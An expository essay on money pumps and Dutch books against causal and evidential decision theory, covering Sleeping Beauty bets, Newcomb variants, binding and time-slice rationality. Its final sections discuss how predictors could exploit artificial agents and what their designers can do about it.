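- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

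She loses $2 however the coin lands. If it lands "grey", she wins $22 on the first bet and loses $24 on the only waking bet. If it lands "opposite", she loses $20 on the first bet and wins $9 on each of two waking bets.

Suppose that she wakes in a white room. Three of the sequences include one, and each includes it once, so halfers and thirders agree that she should give each a probability of 1/3. She therefore gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. A causal Beauty values the waking bet at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and declines it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black one, because nothing but the colour differs. "Opposite" would then bring her $18, so the bet is worth

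2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4.

She accepts, and would accept in a black room for the same reason. She also takes the first bet, which gains her $1 on average. Knowing the bookie's whole plan doesn't help her. If she foresees that she will accept the waking bets, she expects to lose an average of $3 on them, and adding the first bet reduces this to a certain loss of $2.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection. When the agent is in the white room, she counts the bets she would win in a black room. She would lose $24 by accepting in a black room only if a grey room came next, and she has already ruled out that sequence because she sees white walls.

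With these stakes, the book works against any evidential Beauty whose credence in "opposite" is above 4/7, or about 57%. A causal Beauty would accept the waking bet only if her credence were above 8/11, or about 73%. The agreed figure of 2/3 lies between the two. Conitzer also mentions a view that treats Beauty's present awakening as a random draw from a class that includes the white and black rooms but not the grey one. On this view "opposite" has a probability of 1/2, so an evidential Beauty values the waking bet at −$3 and declines it. But leaving out the grey room is hard to justify except by pointing to the bets.

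Zhang's arguments don't help evidential decision theorists avoid this Dutch book. They concern bets in which every awakening is alike, and Zhang agrees that if Beauty sees a piece of paper whose colour varies between awakenings, her credence in heads should be 1/3. That variant has the same structure as Conitzer's, with a day asleep in place of the grey room, so Zhang's evidential halfer would have the 2/3 credence in tails that the book requires.

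She could also escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. The link between the choices doesn't have to be strong, as long as accepting in one room raises her probability of accepting in the other by more than 1/3. If a brain scan had shown that different parts of her brain decide in white and black rooms, the bookie could look for a Beauty whose scan showed the same parts deciding in both.

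The bookie needs no private information, because he can sleep through the experiment and lose his memory alongside Beauty, so that he too knows only the colour of the room. Hitchcock described another book, against thirders, in which the bookie does need private information. On Sunday he sells Beauty a bet on heads at even odds, and on Monday he sells her a bet on tails at the thirder's odds of two to one. She loses however the coin lands, but the bookie has to know that it is Monday. If she knew that he made the second offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer and would refuse it.

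The Dutch book doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one in the white room and one in the black room, who share a bank account. Each takes her own choice as evidence of her twin's, and together they lose the same $2. It is less clear that a joint loss makes either twin irrational, since rational people in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also reach an outcome that both dislike, although the twins, unlike the prisoners, want the same thing.

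*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends keeping both EDT and the usual ways of assigning probabilities in such cases, even though they appear to clash. One way to support that position is to say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her current beliefs, even if she would have planned otherwise on Sunday. Conitzer allows halfers a reply of this kind. The reply explains how each acceptance can be reasonable at the time. But Beauty has the same aims at every stage and knows beforehand what she will do, so she can still foresee on Sunday that she will lose $2.

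### When a causal thirder is safe

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal decision theorist with the thirder's credences cannot fall for any Dutch book that meets three conditions:

- She learns at the start which bets the bookie will offer in each situation, and doesn't forget.
- Her bets affect neither her later awakenings nor the outcomes of other bets.
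- The bookie offers the same bet at any two awakenings that she can't tell apart.

The proof compares two sums. Let v stand for an awakening, r(v) for the coin result that leads to it, and g(v, a) for what act a adds to her winnings there. When Beauty wakes, CDT tells her to choose the act with the highest value of

Σ P(v | what she sees) · g(v, a),

where the sum runs over the awakenings that fit what she sees. A thirder's credence in each of these is P(r(v)) divided by a number that is the same for all of them. The act that she chooses therefore also has the highest value of Σ P(r(v)) · g(v, a), which is the amount that her choice adds to her average winnings as calculated on Sunday. So her choices together maximise that average. She could always make $0 by declining everything, and a set of bets that is sure to lose money would do worse than that.

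The second condition is essential. Conitzer describes a game without a coin toss, in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. The game becomes a money pump against CDT if we subtract $200 from each prize and treat Left as declining an offer and Right as accepting it.

| Number of times she accepts | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| One | +$100 |
| Two | −$200 |
| Three | −$100 |

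Suppose Beauty believes that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she declines on both, she gains $100 by accepting today and nothing by declining. If she accepts on both, she loses $100 in total by accepting today and $200 by declining. CDT therefore tells her to accept each time, and she loses $100. If she follows EDT, she compares always accepting with always declining, and declines. Her credences are not in dispute, since she is certain to wake three times. She loses money under CDT because the value of each choice depends on the others, which violates the second condition.

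### Paying to see more red lights

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that combines memory loss with managing the news. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. Before any torture, they show him a red or green light in each of two rounds. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. After the first round, his captors erase his memory. He is certain that he acts the same way every time he sees red.

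Paying has no effect on whether John is tortured, so a causal decision theorist keeps the dollar. But if John pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may be in the second round, seeing a light he arranged himself. Under EDT, he pays if he fears torture enough that a small drop in its probability is worth a dollar.

Whether paying lowers his probability of torture depends on how he treats evidence about his own place in the scenario. On one view, when he sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this result by making one light bright and the other dim, with a second coin toss to decide the order, so that no two red lights look alike. On all the main views, his chance of torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does.

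Counting what 1,000 such prisoners would see on average shows where the difference comes from.

| | Red lights seen by the 500 whom the captors will torture | Red lights seen by the other 500 | Share seen by those facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Pay at every red light | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is a stronger objection to EDT than XOR Blackmail, because it needs no exotic predictor, only John's knowledge that he acts consistently. The tickle defence doesn't help, since John's actual choice matters here, not the desires that led to it. As in the blackmail cases, the loss is not certain, because about 410 of the 1,000 people who would pay never see a red light and so pay nothing. The other 590 lose $1 or $2 each, and the captors still torture 500.

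## Is resistance to exploitation a fair test of a decision theory?

Followers of both causal and evidential decision theory can lose money that they were free to keep. How much this counts against either theory depends on the standard it has to meet. Three standards often run together in the debate:

- Earning the most: the theory's followers end up at least as rich, on average, as anyone else who faces the same problem.
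- Avoiding expected losses: they never accept an offer that leaves them poorer on average than declining it.
- Avoiding sure losses: they never accept a series of offers that leaves them poorer than declining, whatever happens.

### Earning the most

No theory earns the most in every problem. Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists where the host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The causal decision theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory, since a host could give the worse menu to supporters of any theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore give more weight to voluntary losses, which the agent could have avoided by refusing the offer.

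Newcomb's problem is harder to dismiss than the dinner, because the predictor rewards people for what they will do, whatever their reasons. One-boxers end up richer, and they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells sets out the argument behind the taunt as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
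2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not.

Wells rejects the second step, using a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the million depends on eye colour. A reliable observer looked at the agent yesterday and filled the opaque box only if her eyes seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually collects $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually collects $1,000. Blue is much richer because she has better opportunities, even though she leaves $1,000 behind every month for no reason, while Green takes all the money available to her. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers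 are then rich for the same reason as Blue.

EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because an agent who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing about the opaque box from her own choice. But in Newcomb's problem she doesn't know the result of the scan, and her choice is good evidence of it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore agree that Blue chooses badly and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. If she agrees, though, she can't infer from high earnings alone that a theory gives good advice.

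Differences in wealth sometimes reflect good and bad decisions. Wells gives the example of a box that contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin toss, with no predictor involved. Taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average, so someone who pays $3,000 for it when he could have it free loses $2,000 on average. Both people have the same chance of getting the check, so only their decisions can explain the difference.

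### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

The reply from unequal opportunity assumes that most two-boxers never had a chance to win a million dollars. Ahmed (2019) challenges this assumption in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* with an example adapted from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will.

Jones votes by pressing one button for McCain or another for Obama. Black, who wants Obama to win, has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern that always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to press the McCain button. If the pattern appeared, Black would reprogram the machine so that either button recorded a vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. People who find Frankfurt's examples convincing can say that Jones had an opportunity to press the McCain button, but no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

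Ahmed then has the machine pay money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the pattern appears, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which pressing the Obama button corresponds to taking both boxes. Jones presses it and gets $1,000. By the earlier reasoning, he had an opportunity to press the McCain button, but no opportunity to press it without getting the million. So he had an opportunity to get the million.

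A causal decision theorist can reject the reasoning about the vote. She can say that the pattern did not appear, so the machine was working normally. If Jones had pressed the McCain button anyway, he would have recorded a vote for McCain, and in the second case he would have received nothing. This answer is consistent, but it means she can no longer accept the usual description of Frankfurt's examples. Ahmed claims only that one cannot accept both that description and the reply from unequal opportunity.

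### When evidential decision theorists are the poorer ones

Evidential decision theorists who defend their theory by pointing out that its followers end up richer also need to explain the cases in which they end up poorer. Weatherson gives one such case, the coins-and-signals game, in which the agent announces "Up" or "Down" and a demon guesses how a coin landed. If x is the prize that the agent can win only after heads, followers of Gallow's version of CDT average (108 + x)/4, while followers of EDT average 42 whatever x is. Weatherson sets x at 400, which gives the CDT followers an average of 127.

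| Prize after heads | Average under Gallow's theory | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 127 | 42 |
| 100 | 52 | 42 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 32 | 42 |

The order reverses when the prize falls below 60, although neither theory's advice changes. The theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when the agent can no longer win the prize. Weatherson explains that both theories judge an act by what can still happen when the agent chooses. Average earnings over the whole game instead show which theory she would have done best to adopt before the game began.

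Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. The figure of 127 is not a reason to accept Gallow's theory either, because its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. The criticism doesn't apply to functional decision theory and other theories that evaluate whole policies, since their supporters think that an agent should act on the policy she would have done best to adopt.

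### Losses that both sides recognise

Voluntary losses avoid this difficulty only if both sides agree that a loss has occurred, and they often disagree about expected losses. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a box has a conditional expectation of −$0.25, but at least one box has a causal expectation of $0.50 or more. Someone who says that the buyer accepts an expected loss is therefore averaging as EDT does. The buyer still can't easily dismiss the result, because he expects the same loss himself both before he chooses and after he has paid.

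Even a sure loss can be disputed. Suppose an agent already owns both of Newcomb's boxes and can burn the $1,000 in the transparent one. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box only if he foresaw that she would burn the $1,000. If she follows EDT, she burns it. A causal decision theorist will say that she has thrown away $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The agent will answer that people who burn the $1,000 usually find $1 million, while people who keep it usually don't. This choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with keeping the $1,000 equivalent to taking both boxes, but here it looks like doing nothing.

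*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, shows how much the description matters. Professor Causey keeps putting a finger into electrical sockets and getting a shock. Each socket scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them whether or not they touch it, and the shock is slightly worse if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant melody if touched. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every socket. The people who get hurt are experts who reason the same way.

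In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to shock a visitor with a stun gun "for your own sake". Last week, a machine scanned Evidentia's brain and gave the visitor 20 shocks unless it predicted that Evidentia would shock her today. Shocking the visitor now can't change whether she received those 20 shocks, but it would be good evidence that she didn't.

Both professors seem to cause pain for no reason. But Elga points out that they face essentially the same decision, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the sockets alone should also think Evidentia should fire. Elga concludes that our intuitions mislead us in at least one of the two scenes, and that defenders of either theory should explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

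A fairer test uses a loss that appears in both the causal and the evidential calculation. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-day sale, a causal buyer pays $0.20 on Monday, although he was certain to lose nothing if he refused every offer. In Wells's problem with the light, an evidential decision theorist pays $2,000 to avoid a free signal. Before she pays, the chance of the check is 50% under both theories, whatever she does about the box, so under both she comes out $2,000 behind someone who looks at the light and then takes the box for free.

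Losses like these require at least two choices. When an agent makes a single choice and can decline, neither theory ever recommends an act that is worse than declining by the theory's own measure, which is causal expectation for CDT and conditional expectation for EDT. If losses spread over time do not count, no test of this kind is neutral between the two theories.

### Agents who cannot bind themselves

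One reason to discount such losses is that an agent who could bind herself to a plan would avoid them. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that a perfectly rational agent can lose out simply because she can't fix her later choices in advance. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden.

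Suppose that each piece is half the size of the one before, that the whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, and that expulsion is worth −10. She is sure that taking one piece will not influence whether she takes the others. A single piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she is always better off taking the piece in front of her. She takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have refused them all and ended up with 0.

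Arntzenius and colleagues hold that each of Eve's choices is rational. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist in his place might recommend refusing it, if he thought the others would reason as he did. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject that reasoning.

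*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the same example to cast doubt on money pumps in general, since Eve loses in much the same way as someone with cyclic preferences, yet her preferences have no obvious fault. But her problem differs in an important way from the pumps against CDT and EDT. She has no best plan, because however many pieces she plans to take, she could do better by taking one more. The two-day sale gives the buyer only four plans, and Wells's problem also offers only a few.

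Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the general idea as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The principle would help EDT more than CDT. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would do so before a predictor showed her the contents of the boxes or told her whether she would win a bet. The examples in which she ends up poor would then no longer count against EDT. But binding would not make a causal decision theorist rich in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made the forecast before she was born, so evidential decision theorists could still object that she does not get rich.

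The principle would also excuse some bad results of following CDT. Meacham describes a man in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, who knows that Death is probably waiting in whichever city he will choose. He can reach either city in an hour. Nightfall is in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he isn't in a city by then. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He spends four hours going back and forth, getting tired and thirsty, and then heads for the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and go straight there.

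Meacham states the principle but rejects it. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in one problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in another. Being omniscient would help her too, but nobody thinks that excuses a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Meacham accepts only a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding.

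Wells relies on the same weaker principle in replying that causal decision theorists do well in the problem with the light even though they can't bind themselves either. The same reasoning applies to the two-day sale, where the evidential decision theorist keeps her $0.20 even though she can't bind herself on Monday either. So the weaker principle excuses neither the evidential decision theorist's loss in the first problem nor the causal decision theorist's loss in the second.

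Some theories avoid both losses. Meacham describes one, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do at each point what her initial beliefs would have led her to bind herself to do at the start. This makes binding unnecessary, but the theory can recommend acts that look worse than the losses it prevents. An agent who follows its evidential version and sees two open boxes, one empty and one containing $1,000, takes only the empty one, because a plan to do so would probably have led the predictor to put $1 million in it.

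### Judging one moment at a time

A more radical defence is that nobody ever chooses a sequence of acts, so no sequence can be irrational. Brian Hedden has defended a view of this kind, called time-slice rationality, on which every basic requirement of rationality concerns a single moment. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality...*, explains that the view is appealing because rationality is supposed to help a person decide what to do from her present point of view, which may not include what she did last week. Andreou discusses the opposing view, defended by the philosopher Tenenbaum, that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it.

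If Hedden is right, we need another explanation of why it looks foolish to pay a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. Doody compares two game shows. In each, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes, then chooses which box to take home. In the first show, she puts the voucher in the box with a beach holiday, decides she would rather ski, and takes the other box. In the second, she puts it in the box that probably holds the holiday she wants, learns that a die roll put that holiday in the other box, and takes that one. Each choice makes sense when it is made, and both contestants lose the voucher, but only the first seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the box with the voucher. The second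 wanted the same holiday throughout, so she had nothing to hide.

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the single-moment view to losses over time. It treats a person today and the same person tomorrow as two decision-makers. A sure loss results from both their decisions, so neither fully controls it. Today's self may bind tomorrow's self if she can, or refuse an offer because she expects a bad choice tomorrow. But tomorrow's self is not obliged to do something just because today's self intended it.

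This defence is more convincing for Wells's problem than for the two-day sale. DiGiovanni says that a person's earlier and later selves have no common point of view insofar as they have different evidence. In Wells's problem, the evidential decision theorist's later self has seen the light, and her earlier self has not. In the two-day sale, the buyer on Monday and the buyer on Tuesday have the same evidence about the boxes and want the same thing. Even if we count them as two people, it is odd that two people with the same information and aims are certain to lose $0.20 by following the same theory. We can doubt the theory even if neither of them has broken a rule of rationality.

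Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the single-moment view doesn't affect the original Adversarial Offer either, because the buyer makes only one choice there. But the loss in that case is an expected loss, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate it.

### Putting two prices on one thing

Many philosophers read a Dutch book as a sign that the agent values the same thing in two inconsistent ways. The bettor with the two horses, for example, buys two separate bets for $100 in total and sells a single bet with the same combined payoff for $75. Her two prices would conflict even if there were no bookies. On this reading, the case against exploitable agents doesn't depend on their losing money, so it doesn't matter whether predictors are rare or whether an agent could avoid them.

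Bets at different times are harder to interpret, because people often have good reasons to change the prices at which they would bet. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments (2012)* discusses the Reflection Principle, roughly the idea that people should trust the probabilities they will have later. A bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone who violates it, such as an agent who fears that she will be too sceptical tomorrow. Yet distrusting one's future opinions can be sensible, for instance if one expects to be drunk. Briggs has proposed a test to separate Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that merely exploit self-doubt. The 2012 paper argues that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt, and that without a better test we should reject all Dutch book arguments that involve bets at different times.

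Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to be so dismissive of Dutch books, because they are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and CDT is one way of doing that. She can reply that the Dutch books she relies on involve bets at a single time. The case against her would then be stronger if it showed that she has two prices for the same bet at the same moment.

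### Comparing the two kinds of inconsistency

Causal and evidential decision theorists both sometimes pay to block their own later choices, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causal decision theorist's behaviour in the two-day sale is harder to defend. They compare it with two less troubling changes of mind. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist stops wanting to commit to one box once the predictor has scanned her brain. When the boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist wants to commit to one box before she sees them, but takes both afterwards, because her choice is then no longer evidence of what they contain. Each of these changes follows an event that is relevant under the agent's own theory, whereas no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday in the two-day sale.

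We can check whether each agent's change of mind depends on new evidence by altering what happens between the two choices. If nobody can see the light in Wells's problem, the evidential decision theorist takes the box for free and has no reason to pay a fee. In general, if she learns nothing between two moments, her conditional probabilities stay the same, and so does the value she gives each act. The causal buyer pays on Monday even though he will learn nothing overnight, and he would still pay if a light unrelated to the boxes came on in between. So only her change of mind depends on new evidence.

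The causal buyer's best answer is that the purchase changes overnight from an event he can predict into an act he can choose. He can say that "How well will I do if I reach Tuesday?" and "Which option has the best effects?" are different questions, so he doesn't contradict himself by answering them differently.

This answer is harder to defend if the seller also accepts binding orders on Monday. Suppose, as before, that the buyer assigns probability 0.5 to the forecast having been B1, 0.4 to B2 and 0.1 to neither. The table shows the value of getting box B2 for $1 in three ways.

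| How he gets B2 | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| He places a binding order on Monday | $0.80 | −$0.25 |
| On Monday, he foresees buying it on Tuesday | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| On Tuesday, he buys it | $0.80 | −$0.25 |

The first two rows both describe Monday. In both, the buyer gets the same box at the same price, and the seller made her forecast on Sunday. Yet he would pay $0.20 to avoid buying a box tomorrow, and would also pay for the chance to order one today. If the seller charged $0.30 extra for a binding order, the order would still be worth $0.50 to him, so he would place it and lose $0.55 on average. He can still say that one figure is the value of an act and the other is a forecast, but he can no longer explain the difference by the passage of time, since he gives both figures at the same moment.

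Before she sees the light in Wells's problem, an evidential decision theorist values buying the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. These values are the same whether she imagines committing herself now or predicts what she will do later. They conflict only with the values she will have after seeing the light.

The causal decision theorist can still object that the light explains this change without justifying it. Evidence normally gives people a reason to change their minds because it might have pointed the other way. But the evidential decision theorist knows in advance that she will want to buy the box whether the light is on or off. Elga's play illustrates the oddity with a visitor who remembers whether she received 20 shocks last week and tries to tell Evidentia. Evidentia covers her ears and shouts over her, because either answer would convince her that firing the stun gun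 was pointless. The visitor has all of Evidentia's relevant evidence and more, shares her aim of reducing the number of shocks, and asks her not to fire.

Someone who knows that a better-informed friend with the same aims prefers one act to another would usually follow the friend's preference. Evidentia doesn't, and neither does a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, since anyone who had seen inside the opaque box would want her to take both boxes. A causal decision theorist follows the friend's preference in both cases, but she can't use this principle to defend buying a box in the Adversarial Offer. She knows that a friend who had looked inside the boxes would want her to buy a full one, but she doesn't know which box that is.

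The evidential decision theorist can answer that, in Wells's problem, being better informed does not make her later self better off, since people who look at the light and then buy the box lose $2,000 on average. This is a good reason to avoid the light if she expects to buy the box after seeing it. But the causal buyer has an equally good reason to pay on Monday if he expects to buy a box on Tuesday, and in both cases the agent's own theory recommends the later choice.

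## Artificial agents that trade with parties able to predict them

An agent that never meets a predictor can follow either theory without losing money to these schemes. But an artificial agent may have to trade with predictors, because anyone with a copy of its program can run it to find out what it will do.

### Predicting a program

In the simplest case that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its source code. On Sunday the seller runs the program on Tuesday's offer, sees which box it picks, and leaves that box empty. Her forecast is certain to be right if she gives her copy the same input that the original will receive. A causal decision theorist might say that such a program doesn't follow CDT, because following CDT requires being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory, since no deterministic program with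 known code could then follow the theory.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that each contain a copy of the learning program under test. The environment can train its copy on an invented history, check what the copy does next, and base the real agent's rewards on what the copy does. In one example, the environment works out at every step how the agent would behave if all its past rewards had been zero.

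Even a program that tosses coins is partly predictable. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) points out that a decision procedure given the same input will always make the same choice about whether to toss a coin, although nobody can predict how the coin will land.

Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same offer can end differently. A seller can still predict a model's choice better than chance unless it picks each box equally often. Suppose she makes her offer to a copy of the model 100 times, and it buys B1 in 70 runs and B2 in 30. If she then leaves B1 empty, she can expect the model to choose the empty box about 70% of the time.

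A seller without access to an agent's code can still predict its choices from its past behaviour. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an early example, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting a person's next move from their earlier moves and from other players' games. By October 2020, after about 2.2 million rounds, its reported wins outnumbered its losses by 61%, so it had won about 62% of the rounds that were not ties. The seller of boxes needs far less skill than this, because any accuracy better than chance is enough.

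The record of one artificial agent can also help to predict another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that many agents share a design or an underlying language model, or behave alike because their developers trained them on overlapping data. A trader could therefore buy one agent, study it, and sell to others like it. An agent's own programmers may also be able to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that must decide whether to cooperate with programmers who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy, which is already a problem like Newcomb's.

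### Why anyone would build such an offer

A seller has a reason to look for buyers who follow causal decision theory, because she gains the money they lose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, nobody gains the million that a two-boxer misses.

The profit on each sale may be small, but a seller can use the same predictor on every copy of an agent. The seller who is right 55% of the time and offers a $2.10 prize makes an average of 5.5 cents per box, or $55,000 from a million sales. An automated seller could arrive at this offer without knowing any decision theory, by trying many offers and keeping the profitable ones.

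To sell boxes profitably to an artificial agent, she needs three things:

- a buyer whose decision rule makes it prefer some box to no box;
- a copy of the buyer, or enough dealings with it or its relatives to forecast its choice better than chance;
- a buyer that doesn't choose between the boxes by private randomness.

In Demski's pump, the bookie sells the agent a contract and then buys it back, and he needs to know only the agent's probabilities and expectations. Conitzer's bets in coloured rooms require no forecast, only an agent that forgets its earlier choices or has a psychological twin. An artificial agent that starts every session with no memory of the last is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty, and it may have thousands of twins.

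### What a designer can do

A designer might have the agent settle disputed choices with a private random seed, fix its policy in advance, or have it refuse offers from better-informed parties. The table shows how each measure affects the pumps described so far. "Fixed at the start" means fixed before anyone makes a forecast or the experiment begins.

| Pump | Private random seed | Policy fixed at the start | Refusing better-informed parties |
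|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer, with or without the opt-out | Stops it, unless the seller can foresee or detect the randomising | Stops it | Stops it if the seller knows what is in the boxes |
| Psycho Insurance | Stops the sure loss | Stops it | Stops it if the bookie knows the forecast |
| Demski's contract | Stops it if the gap between the two expectations comes from a forecast | Stops it | No effect |
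| The light in Wells's problem | Reduces the average loss | Stops it | No effect |
| Evidential Blackmail | Reduces the average loss | Stops it | Stops it |
| Conitzer's coloured rooms | Reduces the average loss | Stops it | No effect |

Randomness works well against the seller of boxes because one box is usually full and she can't tell which one the coin will pick. The designer has to build in the coin toss, since a causal agent never has a positive reason to use it. Randomness is a poor defence for an evidential agent, whose best choice in each of the last three problems is simply to refuse. In Wells's problem, for example, an agent that looks at the light and then tosses a coin to decide whether to pay $3,000 for the box averages

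1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × (−$2,000) = −$500.

That is better than the −$1,000 it averages when it pays to avoid the light, but it could have had $1,000 by always taking the box for free.

A policy fixed at the start prevents all six money pumps, whichever theory the designer uses to choose it. If the designer uses CDT to choose the policy only after the seller has made the forecast, the agent avoids the $0.20 fee on Monday but still buys a box on Tuesday.

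Committing to a policy can also lose an agent money. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher releases a virus that costs the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. If the researcher sometimes mistakenly releases the virus against an agent whose policy is to refuse, that agent loses $150 million each time. If he would always release it against an agent that pays, refusing is better on average only if it prevents more than one release in three.

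A ban on trading with better-informed parties would exclude much ordinary business, since most sellers know more than their customers about what they sell. The ban also fails if an outside predictor fills the boxes and the seller never looks inside. The designer could extend it to any trade whose payoff depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. That would cover the boxes and Psycho Insurance whatever the other party knew, but it would also make the agent refuse Newcomb's problem, where even a two-boxer gets at least $1,000.

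A ban on paying to avoid information would leave the evidential agent worse off in Wells's problem. The agent would have to look at the light, and it would then buy the box and lose $2,000 on average instead of $1,000.

An agent could also judge its options by the worst case in a range of probabilities, which can stop a causal buyer from buying a box. Researchers have built learning programs that plan for the worst case over a set of hypotheses, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares them with conventional ones.

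### Agents that change their own code

Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent able to rewrite its own code would fix only some of these problems. In their example, someone is about to copy the agent, which will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Before the copying, a causal agent should change itself into one that cooperates with its copy. The copy will inherit the change, so both will get 2 points instead of 1, and the agent would give up almost a point for the chance to do this. After the copying, the same change looks like a mistake. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, then:

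- U(cooperate) = 2p
- U(defect) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 point for every p. The agent therefore stays as it is, and so does the copy, which reasons the same way. The agent wants the same thing before and after the copying, but afterwards it treats the other player's choice as fixed.

The same happens with the boxes. Before Sunday's forecast, a causal buyer would pay up to $0.25 to become an agent that buys nothing. On Monday it would no longer pay for that change and would rather become an agent certain to buy a box, just as it would place a binding order for one.

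This gives an advantage to anyone who obtained the agent's code early. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can change itself after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this, so he uses the copy to work out whether the agent will change itself to refuse to pay. He releases the virus only if he is confident the agent will pay.

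A causal agent doesn't make itself refuse, because it thinks its decision cannot influence what the researcher concludes from the copy. If it is sure he will conclude that it pays, it expects him to release the virus whatever it decides. Becoming an agent that refuses would then increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to stop someone from changing it in this way. An agent that expected the copy to reach the same decision as itself would accept the change, and the researcher would leave it alone.

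Evidential agents have similar trouble in Wells's problem, where they would want to become causal agents before the light came on but not afterwards.

Unlike the agent, the person who writes its original code can influence any forecast made by examining that code, because the forecast comes later. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT itself recommends building agents that refuse this kind of blackmail. A designer who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore have a purely causal reason not to build an agent that follows CDT. But the designer can't influence forecasts based on older agents. If a trader has already trained a predictor on last year's model and used it to fill the boxes, the new model's designer is too late to affect the prediction, as the causal buyer is on Monday.

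### Allowing some losses

No real program can meet the standard of the classical Dutch book, under which any sure loss is a failure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that obeying the laws of probability takes computation. An agent must give equal probability to logically equivalent statements, and discovering that two statements are equivalent may take a huge calculation.

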